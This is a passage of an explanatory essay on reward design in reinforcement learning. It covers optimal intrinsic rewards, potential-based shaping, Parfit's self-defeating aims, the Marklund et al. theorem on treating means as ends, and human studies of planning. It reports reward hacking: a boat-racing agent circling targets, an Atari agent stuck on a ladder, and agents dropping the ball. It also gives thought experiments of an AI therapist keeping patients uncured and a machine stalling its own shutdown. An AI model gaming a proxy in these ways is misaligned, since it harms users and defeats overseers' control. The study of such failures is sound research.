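| Rewarded for eating alone | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded | – | – | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird that wants only worms does far worse than one that moves at random, because its model is a count of what has followed each action so far. Suppose it finds its first worm in the top corridor. After the bird eats it, the counts still give some chance of finding another there. The model assumes that untried actions have no effect, so it predicts no food anywhere else. So the bird goes back to the top corridor, but no new worm can appear there until it has eaten one somewhere else. Each failure lowers the bird's estimate, yet after a thousand failures it is still about one in a thousand, which is higher than zero, so the bird tries again.

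Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated the same kind of bird over lifetimes of 10,000 steps in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. When the bird's only goal was to eat worms, it ate an average of 1.09 per lifetime. It seems to have found one worm and then got stuck.

The reward for novelty gets the bird unstuck, because after visiting the top corridor it earns little by going back and more by trying the others. The weights may look odd for a designer who cares only about worms. According to Sorg, novelty needs a large weight because it has to both make the bird explore and outweigh the model's false predictions of food. Eating still needs some weight, or the bird would have no reason to eat a worm when it found one.

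A small weight on eating is enough because the novelty reward hardly differs between actions that the bird hasn't taken for a long time. An action last taken 20 steps ago earns 0.95 of the full amount, and one last taken 50 steps ago earns 0.98. After weighting, the difference is about 0.03, while eating is worth 0.147.

The best bird still eats only about 65% as many worms as the unbounded agent, which remembers the corridors it has already searched. In a world this small, a designer could give the bird that memory. Sorg and colleagues varied only the reward and kept the rest of each agent's design fixed. Their results show that changing the reward can improve a limited agent, but giving it a better memory or letting it plan further ahead might improve it more.

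### Avoiding what the agent misunderstands

In the third experiment, a dark room in the middle of the grid covers two squares that the bird can't tell apart. A bird that wants only worms keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. This time the best reward included a heavy penalty for going where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong, and a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried, since the bird has to explore to improve its initially bad model. With this reward the bird took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the bird that wants only worms. The best policy that avoids the room gets 0.0903.

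In the fourth experiment, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and a bird that wants only worms keeps trying to push past the fan. The same three rewards, with slightly different weights, raised the bird's intake from 0.0335 to 0.0806 worms per step. The weights chosen for the dark room also worked well with the fan, giving 0.0782 worms per step. A designer who knows an agent's weaknesses may therefore be able to choose a useful reward without knowing exactly what environment the agent will be in, though two similar grids are weak evidence for this.

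Sorg and colleagues built these four worlds to expose particular weaknesses and chose rewards they expected to help. Their fifth experiment used the acrobot, a standard test problem in which an agent has to swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line. The designer wants this done in as few steps as possible. The agent learns by Q-learning and can represent the arm's position only approximately. Rewarding it for the height of the tip improved its performance at every level of precision except the coarsest.

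### Hunger, play and curiosity

Finding a good reward can take far more computation than the agent has. Sorg and colleagues simulated many lives of their birds before choosing the weights. Evolution has had far more lives to work with, and Singh and colleagues model it as an optimal reward problem. Natural selection takes the place of the designer, its objective is reproductive success, and the internal rewards are the things that animals seek for their own sake, such as food, play and the satisfaction of curiosity.

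In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an animal lives on a grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food. To get it, the animal must open the box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The boxes' locations vary between animals but stay the same throughout each animal's life. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards.

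In one version, each animal lived for 20,000 steps, but there was no food for the first 10,000. The best reward penalized hunger slightly less when the animal was beside a box that had just opened (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). With this reward, the animal spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so when food arrived, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. An animal rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point. Some other rewards made the animals open boxes even more often, but those animals neglected to eat.

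Singh and colleagues cite evidence that real animals find exploring rewarding in itself, and don't just value it because it has led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Exploring also keeps its appeal when no food follows, while a liking learned from food would fade.

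The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels offered an explanation in 2006 for why selection would build in such intermediate goals. In a passage that Singh and colleagues quote, they argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. Without that understanding, "there is evolutionary value in placing utility on intermediate actions", such as eating and having sex. Sorg repeats their example of people who stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and someone who makes a mistake may not live to learn from it, so a general fear of snakes can work better than judging each snake individually.

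The simulations fit this explanation, but they don't show that human curiosity or fear evolved this way. Singh and colleagues chose the features that a reward could depend on and searched the possibilities systematically, whereas evolution can only work with the variants that mutation produces. The simulations do show that a liking for something useless in itself can raise an animal's reproductive success, even when the animal can learn.

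### Would better estimates be enough?

Some of these results may have a simpler explanation, which is that the agents only needed better guidance and a new goal was one way to provide it. For example, the saver who looked only one step ahead chose correctly once she had a good estimate for Saved, without wanting money for its own sake.

Designers often guide an agent by paying it for progress, which can go badly wrong. Sorg describes a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for riding towards its goal but lost nothing for riding away from it, and rode in circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. They take a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function of the state, and define the new reward as

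$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back when it leaves. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big(\gamma \Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2 \Phi(s_2) - \gamma \Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3 \Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2 \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3 \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

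Over $H$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as $H$ grows. The second term depends only on where the agent started. In the long run, the bonuses therefore change every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

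Suppose the saver gives Saved a potential of 5 and Broke and Home a potential of 0, and does not discount. She gains 5 when she reaches Saved and loses 5 when she buys the flat, so saving and then buying is worth (−1 + 5) + (−1 − 5) + 10 = 8 to her, the same as without the bonuses. Staying in Saved for another year earns no bonus. The bonuses let her choose correctly by looking only one step ahead, without changing her goal. From Broke, saving scores −1 − 1 + 5 = 3 and spending scores −2. From Saved, buying scores −1 + 10 − 5 = 4 and staying scores −2. (The 3 and the 4 add up to 7 rather than 8 because both include the −1 for Saved.)

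Sorg, Singh and Lewis compare this method with freely chosen rewards in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. They point out that for a planner that stops after $H$ steps, the term $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H)$ remains. This term has the same effect as a leaf estimate, the rough estimate $h$ that a planner adds at its last step, so potential-based bonuses and leaf estimates lead to the same ranking of plans.

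If an agent's only problem is how far ahead it can plan, the true values of states are perfect estimates to use where its planning stops, and no other reward can do better. This applies to the bird in the first experiment once its model is accurate. Its taste for novelty substituted for good estimates of how much each position was worth, and with those estimates it could have kept the designer's goal.

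The bird that couldn't see the worm, by contrast, already planned without any limit on depth, so potential-based bonuses would have cancelled out of its plans and it would have kept returning to the same empty corridor. Singh and colleagues conclude that it needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently.

Many planners also make errors during the search itself. Sparse Sampling, for example, considers only a few randomly drawn outcomes of each action. When it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to favour actions whose sampled outcomes happened to be unusually good. UCT tries many sequences of actions and averages their results, including early attempts that contain bad moves. Leaf estimates are less able to correct these errors, because they depend only on where a sequence ends. If two sequences have the same length, start and finish, but one passes close to a pit,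 a leaf estimate adds the same amount to both. A freely chosen reward can penalise the one that passes close to the pit.

Sorg tested this in a maze of 25 squares with eight pits, where an action sometimes sent the agent sideways. At every search depth Sorg tried, Sparse Sampling agents did better with freely chosen rewards than with learned leaf estimates. Even the true values were not ideal leaf estimates. An agent that used them did better looking one step ahead than three, because sampling errors build up in a deeper search. In a version of the maze without chance, a UCT agent looking five steps ahead did better with learned leaf estimates than with the true values.

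The results were less clear in the board game Othello. When the agents looked two moves ahead, freely chosen rewards were no better than leaf estimates. At 16 moves, freely chosen rewards beat every alternative, but at 32 moves the best rewards of each kind did not differ significantly in the statistical sense. A designer therefore has little reason to change an agent's goal if the agent's only limit is that it can't look far enough ahead and good estimates are available. The case for a different goal is stronger when the agent misperceives its situation, has a faulty model, or makes errors throughout its planning.

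### Aims that suffer from being pursued

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a theory tells each person what to aim at. Parfit calls the theory indirectly individually self-defeating if people who try to achieve those aims achieve them less well than they would have otherwise. One theory he examines says that each person should try to make her own life go as well as possible.

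Parfit's example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She works so hard that she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed for a time. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But she would work less only if she cared less about her books, and then she would find her work boring. So her life goes better than it would if making it go well were her main aim.

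Limited computation is only one reason an agent may do better with a substitute goal. It explains the bird's case, since a bird with unlimited computation would lose nothing by pursuing worms alone. But Kate's problem does not depend on limited reasoning. Even if she could calculate perfectly what was best for her, she would be worse off caring less about her books, because her work would become dull.

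Parfit did not think that such cases refute the theory. The theory can imply that Kate should keep her desire to write good books, just as a designer who wants worms eaten can build a bird that likes novelty. According to the theory, Kate still acts irrationally when she works until she collapses, but she is acting on a desire that it would be irrational for her to lose.

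## What happens when a means is pursued as an end?

The bird's taste for novelty worked well because a computer search had tried many rewards and kept the one that led to the most worms. An agent can also acquire a goal without any such test, by starting to treat a means as good in itself because it usually leads to something good. The saver did this when she mistook the value of 9 in Saved for a reward and counted it every year. She chose badly because she had confused value with reward completely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which even a slight confusion leads to the worst possible result.

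### Rehearsing for ever

The example has three states. In the common state, where the agent spends most of its time, the reward is 0. Each time the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and arrives in the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal state, which has a large reward $M$. From the terminal state, it always returns to the common state.

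Suppose a pianist waits a long time for a booking, puts up with a week of rehearsal that she dislikes, enjoys the concert, and then waits for the next booking. Suppose also that nothing stops her from postponing the concert and rehearsing for another week.

The agent should maximize its long-run average reward per step. Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It receives a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19 over an average of 102 steps. This is about 0.19 per step, the highest average any policy can achieve. An agent that never leaves the common state averages 0. An agent that enters the instrumental state and stays there averages −1, the lowest possible average. Marklund and colleagues call this outcome severe misalignment.

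Now give the agent a proxy reward that is correct for the common and terminal states but assigns $x$ to the instrumental state. By this proxy, staying in the instrumental state earns $x$ a step, while moving on earns $20 + x$ every 102 steps. Staying is better if

$$x > \frac{20 + x}{102}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad x > \frac{20}{101} \approx 0.198.$$

If the pianist gives herself a reward of 0.2 for each week of rehearsal, which is 1% of what a concert is worth to her, her best plan by that measure is to rehearse forever, even though she would get more of the true reward by staying at home.

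The reward of 20 counts for so little because the agent can collect it only once in 102 steps, so even a small reward that it can collect at every step can compete. A shorter wait raises the threshold. Marklund and colleagues draw their diagrams with $\epsilon = 1/15$, an average wait of 15 steps, which gives a threshold of 20/16 = 1.25.

### How much confusion is too much?

A designer would rarely make up a number like 0.2. Marklund and colleagues study proxies that go wrong because they mix value into reward, which they call conflation. Defining conflation requires the value of each state, but this example never ends, so the total reward from a state onward can grow without limit. They therefore use relative value, which adds up only how far each reward lies above or below the best possible average.

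Only differences between relative values matter, so the common state can have a value of 0. The instrumental state has a value of 18.6, because an agent there has skipped an average wait of 100 steps, each earning 0.186 less than the best average. The terminal state has a value of 19.8, its reward of 20 minus the best average of 0.186.

A proxy reward $\hat{r}$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ if, for every state $s$,

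$$c\,\hat{r}(s) + k = (1 - \beta)\, r(s) + \beta\, V_*(s)$$

for some number $k$, some positive $c$ and some $\beta$ greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ allow for a change of scale or starting point, which makes no difference to which policy is best. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At 1, the proxy consists entirely of value. With $c = 1$ and $k = 0$, the example gives these figures:

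| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward, common | Proxy reward, instrumental | Proxy reward, terminal | Best policy by the proxy | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 20 | Move on | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.02 | 19.99 | Move on | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 | Stay | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 | Stay | −1 |

The best policy by the proxy changes when the degree of confusion reaches about 0.06. Below that, the confusion does no harm, and above it the agent gets the worst possible average. No intermediate result occurs because the best policy by the proxy is either to keep moving or to stay.

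Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. The proof in the extended version of the paper (2025) assumes that $\epsilon$ is less than a third of the minimum degree, $\beta_*$, and that $M$ is more than $9/\beta_*^2$. For a minimum degree of 0.1, $M$ must therefore be above 900 for the proof to apply, although the table shows that 20 can be enough. When $\epsilon$ is small, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds roughly $1/M + \epsilon$. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, a degree of 0.003 would be enough.

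Even a slight degree can have a large effect on the reward for a single step, because value adds up reward over many steps. A degree of 0.06 raises the proxy reward of the instrumental state from −1 to about 0.2. This change is small compared with the reward of 20 for reaching the goal, but it turns a negative reward into a positive one. A designer who checked the sign of each reward would notice it, at least in a world of three states.

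### Signposts and payoffs

The values 0, 18.6 and 19.8 are all correct, and an agent can use them to choose where to go next without getting stuck. Suppose it always heads for the neighbouring state with the highest value. From the common state it tries to reach the instrumental state, because 18.6 is more than 0. From there it moves on, because 19.8 is more than 18.6. It ends up with the best possible average, 0.19.

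If the agent receives the same numbers as rewards, staying in the instrumental state yields 18.6 per step. Moving on yields 18.6 + 19.8 = 38.4, but only once every 102 steps, or about 0.38 per step. So the agent stays, and its true average reward is −1 per step.

Two agents can store identical information about the world but behave differently because one treats a subgoal as a means and the other treats it as an end. The first has no reason to return to the subgoal after reaching it, while the second tries to reach it as often as possible. Potential-based bonuses, which depend on the change in estimated progress from one state to the next, are safe because the agent can't gain extra reward by lingering at the subgoal.

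How far ahead the agent looks also matters. If an agent collects the values as payoffs but looks only one step ahead, it compares 18.6 for staying with 19.8 for moving on, so it moves on, just like the agent that follows signposts. If it looks two steps ahead, it can get 19.8 + 0 by moving on at once, or 18.6 + 19.8 by staying for one more step and then moving on. It therefore stays and plans to leave at the next step. But the same calculation gives the same answer at every step, so it never leaves, just as the pianist would keep postponing the concert by another week.

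One can also turn value into a reward that doesn't trap the agent. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the best action in that state. In the example, moving has an advantage of 0 in both states where the agent has a choice. Staying has an advantage of about −1.19 in the instrumental state and −0.19 in the common state. An agent rewarded with advantages therefore has no reason to stay in either state. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues (2024) studied such rewards and noted that they leave the best policies unchanged. But the agents in Knox's experiments did poorly when the learned rewards only approximated the advantages. In the pianist's case, overestimating the advantage of staying at home by just over 0.19 would be enough to keep her there.

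### When a means becomes a trap

Marklund and colleagues name two properties of the environment that make an agent sensitive to conflation. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

Removing either property from the example shows why it matters. If bookings came immediately, the agent would always leave the common state at the first attempt, a full round would take three steps, and the values would be 0, 6.33 and 13.67. An agent that collected these values as rewards would average 6.33 by staying in the instrumental state and 6.67 by moving on, so it would move on, and even complete conflation would do no harm. The agent would also be safe if it couldn't stay in the instrumental state. If rehearsal were mildly pleasant, with a true reward of 0.1, an agent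 that stayed there forever would lose only about half of the best average reward.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in many larger environments that have the two properties, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real cases, since a proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

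They illustrate how the problem might arise in practice with an imaginary AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often expose a patient to a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as hand-washing, and ask the patient to hold off for a minute, then for progressively longer periods. A proxy reward learned from professional transcripts may include credit for the short periods. Since a cured patient stops coming, the AI would get no more reward from that patient, so it may maximize its proxy reward by never asking for more than a minute. A company that noticed this would presumably correct it, but the system might then get stuck on some other intermediate step.

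In another of their examples, a user wants to switch off a machine that has learned to treat steps towards being switched off as rewarding in themselves. The machine can collect these rewards only while it is on, so it may keep taking the steps without ever finishing. This differs from the usual worry, which is that a machine will resist being switched off because it can't achieve its other goals once it is off. Both examples are thought experiments, so they show how the mechanism could work but not how often it occurs.

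### Learning a goal from somebody's choices

A designer who can't write down a reward can try to infer one from what people choose. In a common method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, a person watches pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and says which is better. A program then looks for the reward that best explains the answers. The method assumes that the probability of choosing a clip depends only on the rewards within it.

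People may also take into account where a clip leaves the agent. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and be thinking about her health. Marklund and colleagues use a model in which the desirability of a clip is the sum of the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it stops. If $D(h)$ is the desirability of clip $h$, the person chooses $h$ over another clip $h'$ with probability

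$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{D(h') - D(h)}}.$$

Suppose each clip lasts for one step and both clips in a pair start in the same state. The reward of the starting state counts towards both clips and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the states where the clips end. The program ignores value, so it attributes the whole difference to reward. By Theorem 2, if there are enough comparisons and they link all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant, and the degree of conflation is 1.

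In the three-state example, a person compares a clip of the agent staying in the common state with one of it reaching the instrumental state. The values are 0 and 18.6, so she nearly always chooses the second clip. The program infers that the instrumental state's reward is 18.6 higher, when it is actually 1 lower. She also compares staying in the instrumental state with moving on to the terminal state. These values differ by only 1.2, so she chooses moving on about 77% of the time. The program infers that the terminal state's reward is slightly higher, when it is actually 21 higher.

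All her choices were sensible, and an agent that copied the option she chose more often would do perfectly. But an agent that maximises the learned reward gets stuck. According to Theorem 3, this happens for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, provided that

$$M > \frac{1 + \epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 - \epsilon^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the condition is $M > 1.01$. A trip to the terminal state is worth making only if $M > 1$, so when the wait is long, the result covers almost every case in which the agent should make the trip.

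With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, but Marklund and colleagues state that this still leads to severe misalignment. Their proofs also assume that the person knows the correct value of every state, which nobody does in a complicated environment. The most important assumption is that people judge a clip partly by what it will lead to, which researchers can check.

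Some evidence for this comes from a 2015 study by Ho and others, which Marklund and colleagues cite. It found that people training an agent tend to give feedback on how good an action is compared with the best one available. An agent that treats this feedback as immediate reward can learn to stay in states that offer no reward.

### Agents that got stuck

Designers ran into the problem long before anyone proved a theorem about it. The cyclist that rode in circles came from a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. In the same year, Sutton and Barto warned in a textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to achieve them "without achieving the real goal". In 2016, Amodei and Clark described an agent playing a boat-racing game. They wanted it to complete laps as quickly as possible, but it earned its reward by hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in a circle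 and hit the same few targets repeatedly, without completing the lap.

In both cases, people had written the rewards by hand. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games with rewards learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. They then froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the true score fell sharply.

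Marklund and colleagues trace one of these failures to conflation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. In a video from Ibarz and colleagues, the proxy reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder, and the agent then stays on the ladder instead of continuing the game. The top of the ladder is a means, but the agent can keep getting reward there indefinitely, while completing the level ends the game.

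The case is a good illustration of an agent stuck on a means, but it is weaker evidence for Theorem 2. The frozen models seem to have learned from a program's labels, since Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and had only one run with human labels. The program picked whichever clip had the better game score, without looking ahead as a person might. Ibarz and colleagues also give another possible reason the agent got stuck. Over short intervals, the learned reward matched the true one only roughly, so an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. If the model assigns reward a moment before the agent earns any points, the agent can get stuck on whatever comes just before success, even if nobody has confused means with ends.

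Their experiments with human judges are closer to the theorem. Ibarz and colleagues told the judges to consider only the visible outcome in each clip, but the judges still favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeats the same useless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the human judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalised the agent for dying, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Labelling mistakes also hurt performance a lot in that game, so the judge's aims explain only part of the poor result.

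The agents rarely kept exploiting the reward when people or programs continued to judge new clips during training, because the exploitative behaviour appeared in the clips and received poor ratings. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model.

### Do people do this too?

People also rely on stored values, and psychologists have ways to measure how much. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a game in which a player chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. On the planet, the player chooses an alien, who may hand over treasure.

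Suppose the player's ship goes to the planet it rarely visits, and she wins treasure there. A player who plans ahead will tend to take the other ship next, because it usually goes to that planet. A player who relies on stored values will tend to take the same ship again, because treasure followed that choice last time. Most people mix the two strategies, but when they had to remember numbers while playing, they relied almost entirely on stored values. In a different version of the game, where planning brought in more treasure, people planned more when the prizes were five times as large. Larger prizes did not increase planning in the original game, where planning makes no difference to average winnings. So people seem to use stored values partly because planning takes effort, and to plan when the effort is worthwhile.

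These players stored the value of an action, but Kool and colleagues suggest that habit can also select a goal. For example, someone may check the traffic reports before leaving work every day out of habit, but still have to plan how to do so, such as by choosing which radio station to try. Cushman and Morris noted that most research treats habits and plans as competing with each other. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), they studied how the two work together and found that people's history of rewards influences which goals they select.

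A later experiment, reported in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024), looked at what happens when the rewards stop. Its 86 participants saw a field of moving coloured shapes, and on each trial a symbol told them whether to judge the colour, the shape or the direction of movement. For each person, correct answers under one of these rules earned 50 cents 85% of the time, compared with 15% of the time under the other two. After six blocks of trials and a six-minute break, the participants did two more blocks, knowing they could not win anything.

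Participants were still more accurate and about 1.7% faster with the rule that used to pay well. The improvement in accuracy was small, enough to take someone from 75% of answers right to about 77.5%. Ballard and colleagues had also expected people to find it harder to switch away from the well-paid rule, as with a habit, but found no reliable sign of this. Since a symbol indicated which rule to use, the experiment could not show whether participants would have *chosen* the old rule when it no longer paid.

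In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, the goal also changed from trial to trial, and participants had to learn how likely each action was to produce a gold or a black circle. The gold circle had value only when the goal was to seek reward. As the title indicates, people tended to keep pursuing the goal of avoiding punishment.

None of these experiments shows people treating a means as an end in the full sense. A person may keep pursuing an old goal because she relies on an outdated stored value, or because she now finds the goal rewarding in itself. Both explanations fit the woman who still saves for a flat she already owns. If a stored value from her years of renting guides her, she should stop once she thinks it through and sees that there is nothing left to buy. If she now finds the balance itself rewarding, thinking it through will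 not change her mind, because she isn't wrong about what the money leads to. A friend could learn more by asking about her plans than by watching her save.

Her situation has both properties that make conflation harmful. She can't buy her first flat again, and she can keep saving as long as she has an income. She also gives something up each month she saves, such as the holiday she turned down.

### Taking up an end on purpose

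Many means don't have these properties, and a person may lose nothing by coming to care about them. Suppose a man learns to cook because he wants cheap meals and then becomes fond of cooking. He can't cook for long without producing a meal, so he still gets what he originally wanted, whether or not he is thinking about it. Even if he cooks more than he needs to, he enjoys it.

He might also have a good reason to encourage the fondness. Suppose a woman moves to a new town and joins a choir to make friends. If she cares only about making friends, she will find the rehearsals long, and the other singers will notice that she isn't interested in the music. She will probably make more friends if she comes to love singing for its own sake. She resembles Parfit's writer, Kate, whose life goes better because she cares about something other than how well it goes. The new arrival can foresee this, so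 it would be rational for her to try to develop the interest.

When the choir member comes to love singing, singing really becomes rewarding to her. This can't happen to an agent in the three-state example, whose true reward in the instrumental state is −1 however long it stays there and whatever its proxy assigns to that state. Keeping the true reward fixed makes sense when a machine works for somebody else, because a proxy that rewards a means does not make the user like that means.

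Suppose the pianist came to enjoy rehearsing, so that a week of it was worth 1 to her instead of −1. Rehearsing forever would then average 1 a week, compared with about 0.21 for giving a concert whenever she could. Never performing again would be right by her new ends but the worst life available by her old ones. These averages don't determine which ends we should judge her by, and asking her may not help, because after enough rehearsals she will answer as someone who likes rehearsing.

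## When do these goals harm the agent that holds them?

The pianist who learns to enjoy rehearsing is hard to judge because her terminal goals change. Many agents keep the same terminal goals and still serve them poorly. Behaviour is self-destructive if it serves the agent's terminal goals less well than another option the agent had at the time.

A goal doesn't harm an agent in this sense just because bad luck spoils the outcome. If the saver buys a sound flat and a freak flood ruins it, buying was still her best option given what she could have known. Nor is a goal harmful just because it reflects unusual tastes. A climber who risks her life on a mountain may value the climb more than the years she could lose. Nobody can tell whether she does from the climb alone, though it is a bad sign if she wishes she could give up climbing. Redish notes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*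 (2021) that everyone has some habit they wish they could give up.

An agent can have a better option but be unable to discover in time that it is better, so even a bounded-optimal program can behave self-destructively in some situations.

### Paying to postpone a loss

The horizon effect, in which a planner ignores whatever happens just after the last step it considers, can make a chess program throw away its own pieces. Suppose a program is about to lose a rook, worth 5 points, whatever it does. The program searches three half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn. If it makes an ordinary move, its opponent takes the rook on the second half-move, and the program counts −5. But it can also offer a pawn, worth 1 point, in a way that forces the opponent to respond first. The opponent then takes the pawn on the second half-move and the rook on the fourth. The search stops after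 the third, so the program counts only the lost pawn, −1.

Since −1 is better than −5, it gives up the pawn. Then it loses the rook anyway and ends at −6.

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, named the effect. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) traced it to the interaction between the rule that stops the search and the formula that scores the final position. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), gives an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program playing White pushes a pawn to threaten a knight, Black takes the pawn, and the search ends before the bishop is in danger again. On its next turn the program finds the same threat and would probably trade a rook for a bishop to delay it once more. If a pawn is worth 1, a bishop 3 and a rook 5, the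 program loses 1 point for the pawn, 2 in the trade and 3 when the bishop is finally captured, for a total of 6 instead of 3. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

The program's terminal goal, if one can call it that, is to win the game. In practice it instead pursues the position that looks best three half-moves ahead. Each sacrifice is correct by that standard, but the program looks three half-moves ahead again on its next turn and makes another sacrifice. A borrower can get into the same trouble. Suppose she owes €500 and can pay a €75 fee to postpone the debt for a month. If she looks only one month ahead, she compares €75 with €500 and pays the fee. After seven months she has paid €525 in fees and still owes €500.

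A short horizon can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. Two preparatory bishop moves would guarantee a new queen, but the program's search stops before the queen appears. The program pushes the pawn at once, and Black gives up a knight for it. White is still ahead but must force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

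Programmers reduced the problem by extending the search until no capture was about to change the score. In the rook example, the longer search reaches the fourth half-move, so offering the pawn scores −6 and the program keeps the pawn. This doesn't help the trapped bishop, because the threat there is a pawn move that captures nothing and the extended search considers only captures. Richard Greenblatt's program of 1967 checked its preferred line two half-moves further, which exposes a threat that is one move away but not a slower one. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon back would never be enough. His own program used the same rules throughout its search instead of switching to captures near the end. It solved some problems that were too deep for other programs, but it did not play a good complete game. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992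 still called the effect "an unresolved defect" of chess programs.

### Dropping a plan at the first large loss

People also cut their planning short, and large losses seem to be one cause. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers plan routes through six boxes on a screen. From each box, they could press one of two keys to move to a different box, and every move won or lost them a fixed sum. After learning the layout, they started from a random box and had to earn as much as they could in two to eight moves. With eight moves, there are 256 possible routes.

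The small wins and losses were 20 pence and the large win was 140 pence. The large loss was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the third. In the 140-pence group, at least one of the best routes always avoided the large loss, so volunteers could save effort by ignoring everything after it without earning less. In the other groups, the best route sometimes went through the large loss, and ignoring what came after it cost the 70-pence group the most money.

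Huys and colleagues fitted a model in which a person may stop exploring a route at any step and count the rest of it as zero. The probability of stopping after a large loss can differ from the probability of stopping elsewhere. Suppose one route loses 70 pence and then wins 140, while another wins 20 in total. The first is worth 70. Somebody who stops half the time at the loss will value it at

$$-70 + 0.5 \times 140 = 0,$$

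and will choose the second route, which leaves her 50 pence worse off.

By the model's estimates, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere. The probability of stopping there did not differ detectably between the groups, although stopping had no downside in one group and a large one in another. Volunteers accepted a loss at the start of a short route, but many avoided the same stretch when it came later in a longer route.

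A dislike of losing did not account for the results. The volunteers weighed a large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but the model still fitted better when it also allowed for stopping at losses. The evidence that people can't adjust this habit is weaker. Groups of 15 or 16 are too small to show that the stopping rates were equal, and Huys and colleagues analysed only 24 routes per person, after 24 for practice. With more at stake or more time, the volunteers might have learned to keep planning past a loss.

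The same experiment produced another kind of mistake. Moving into one of the boxes cost 20 pence but made a large reward available on the next move. When volunteers had only one move left, they could not collect that reward, and the alternative would have won them 20 pence. They still chose the costly box about 40% of the time. They seem to have relied on a stored value that was right on average but wrong for the last move.

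### A stored value that cannot fall

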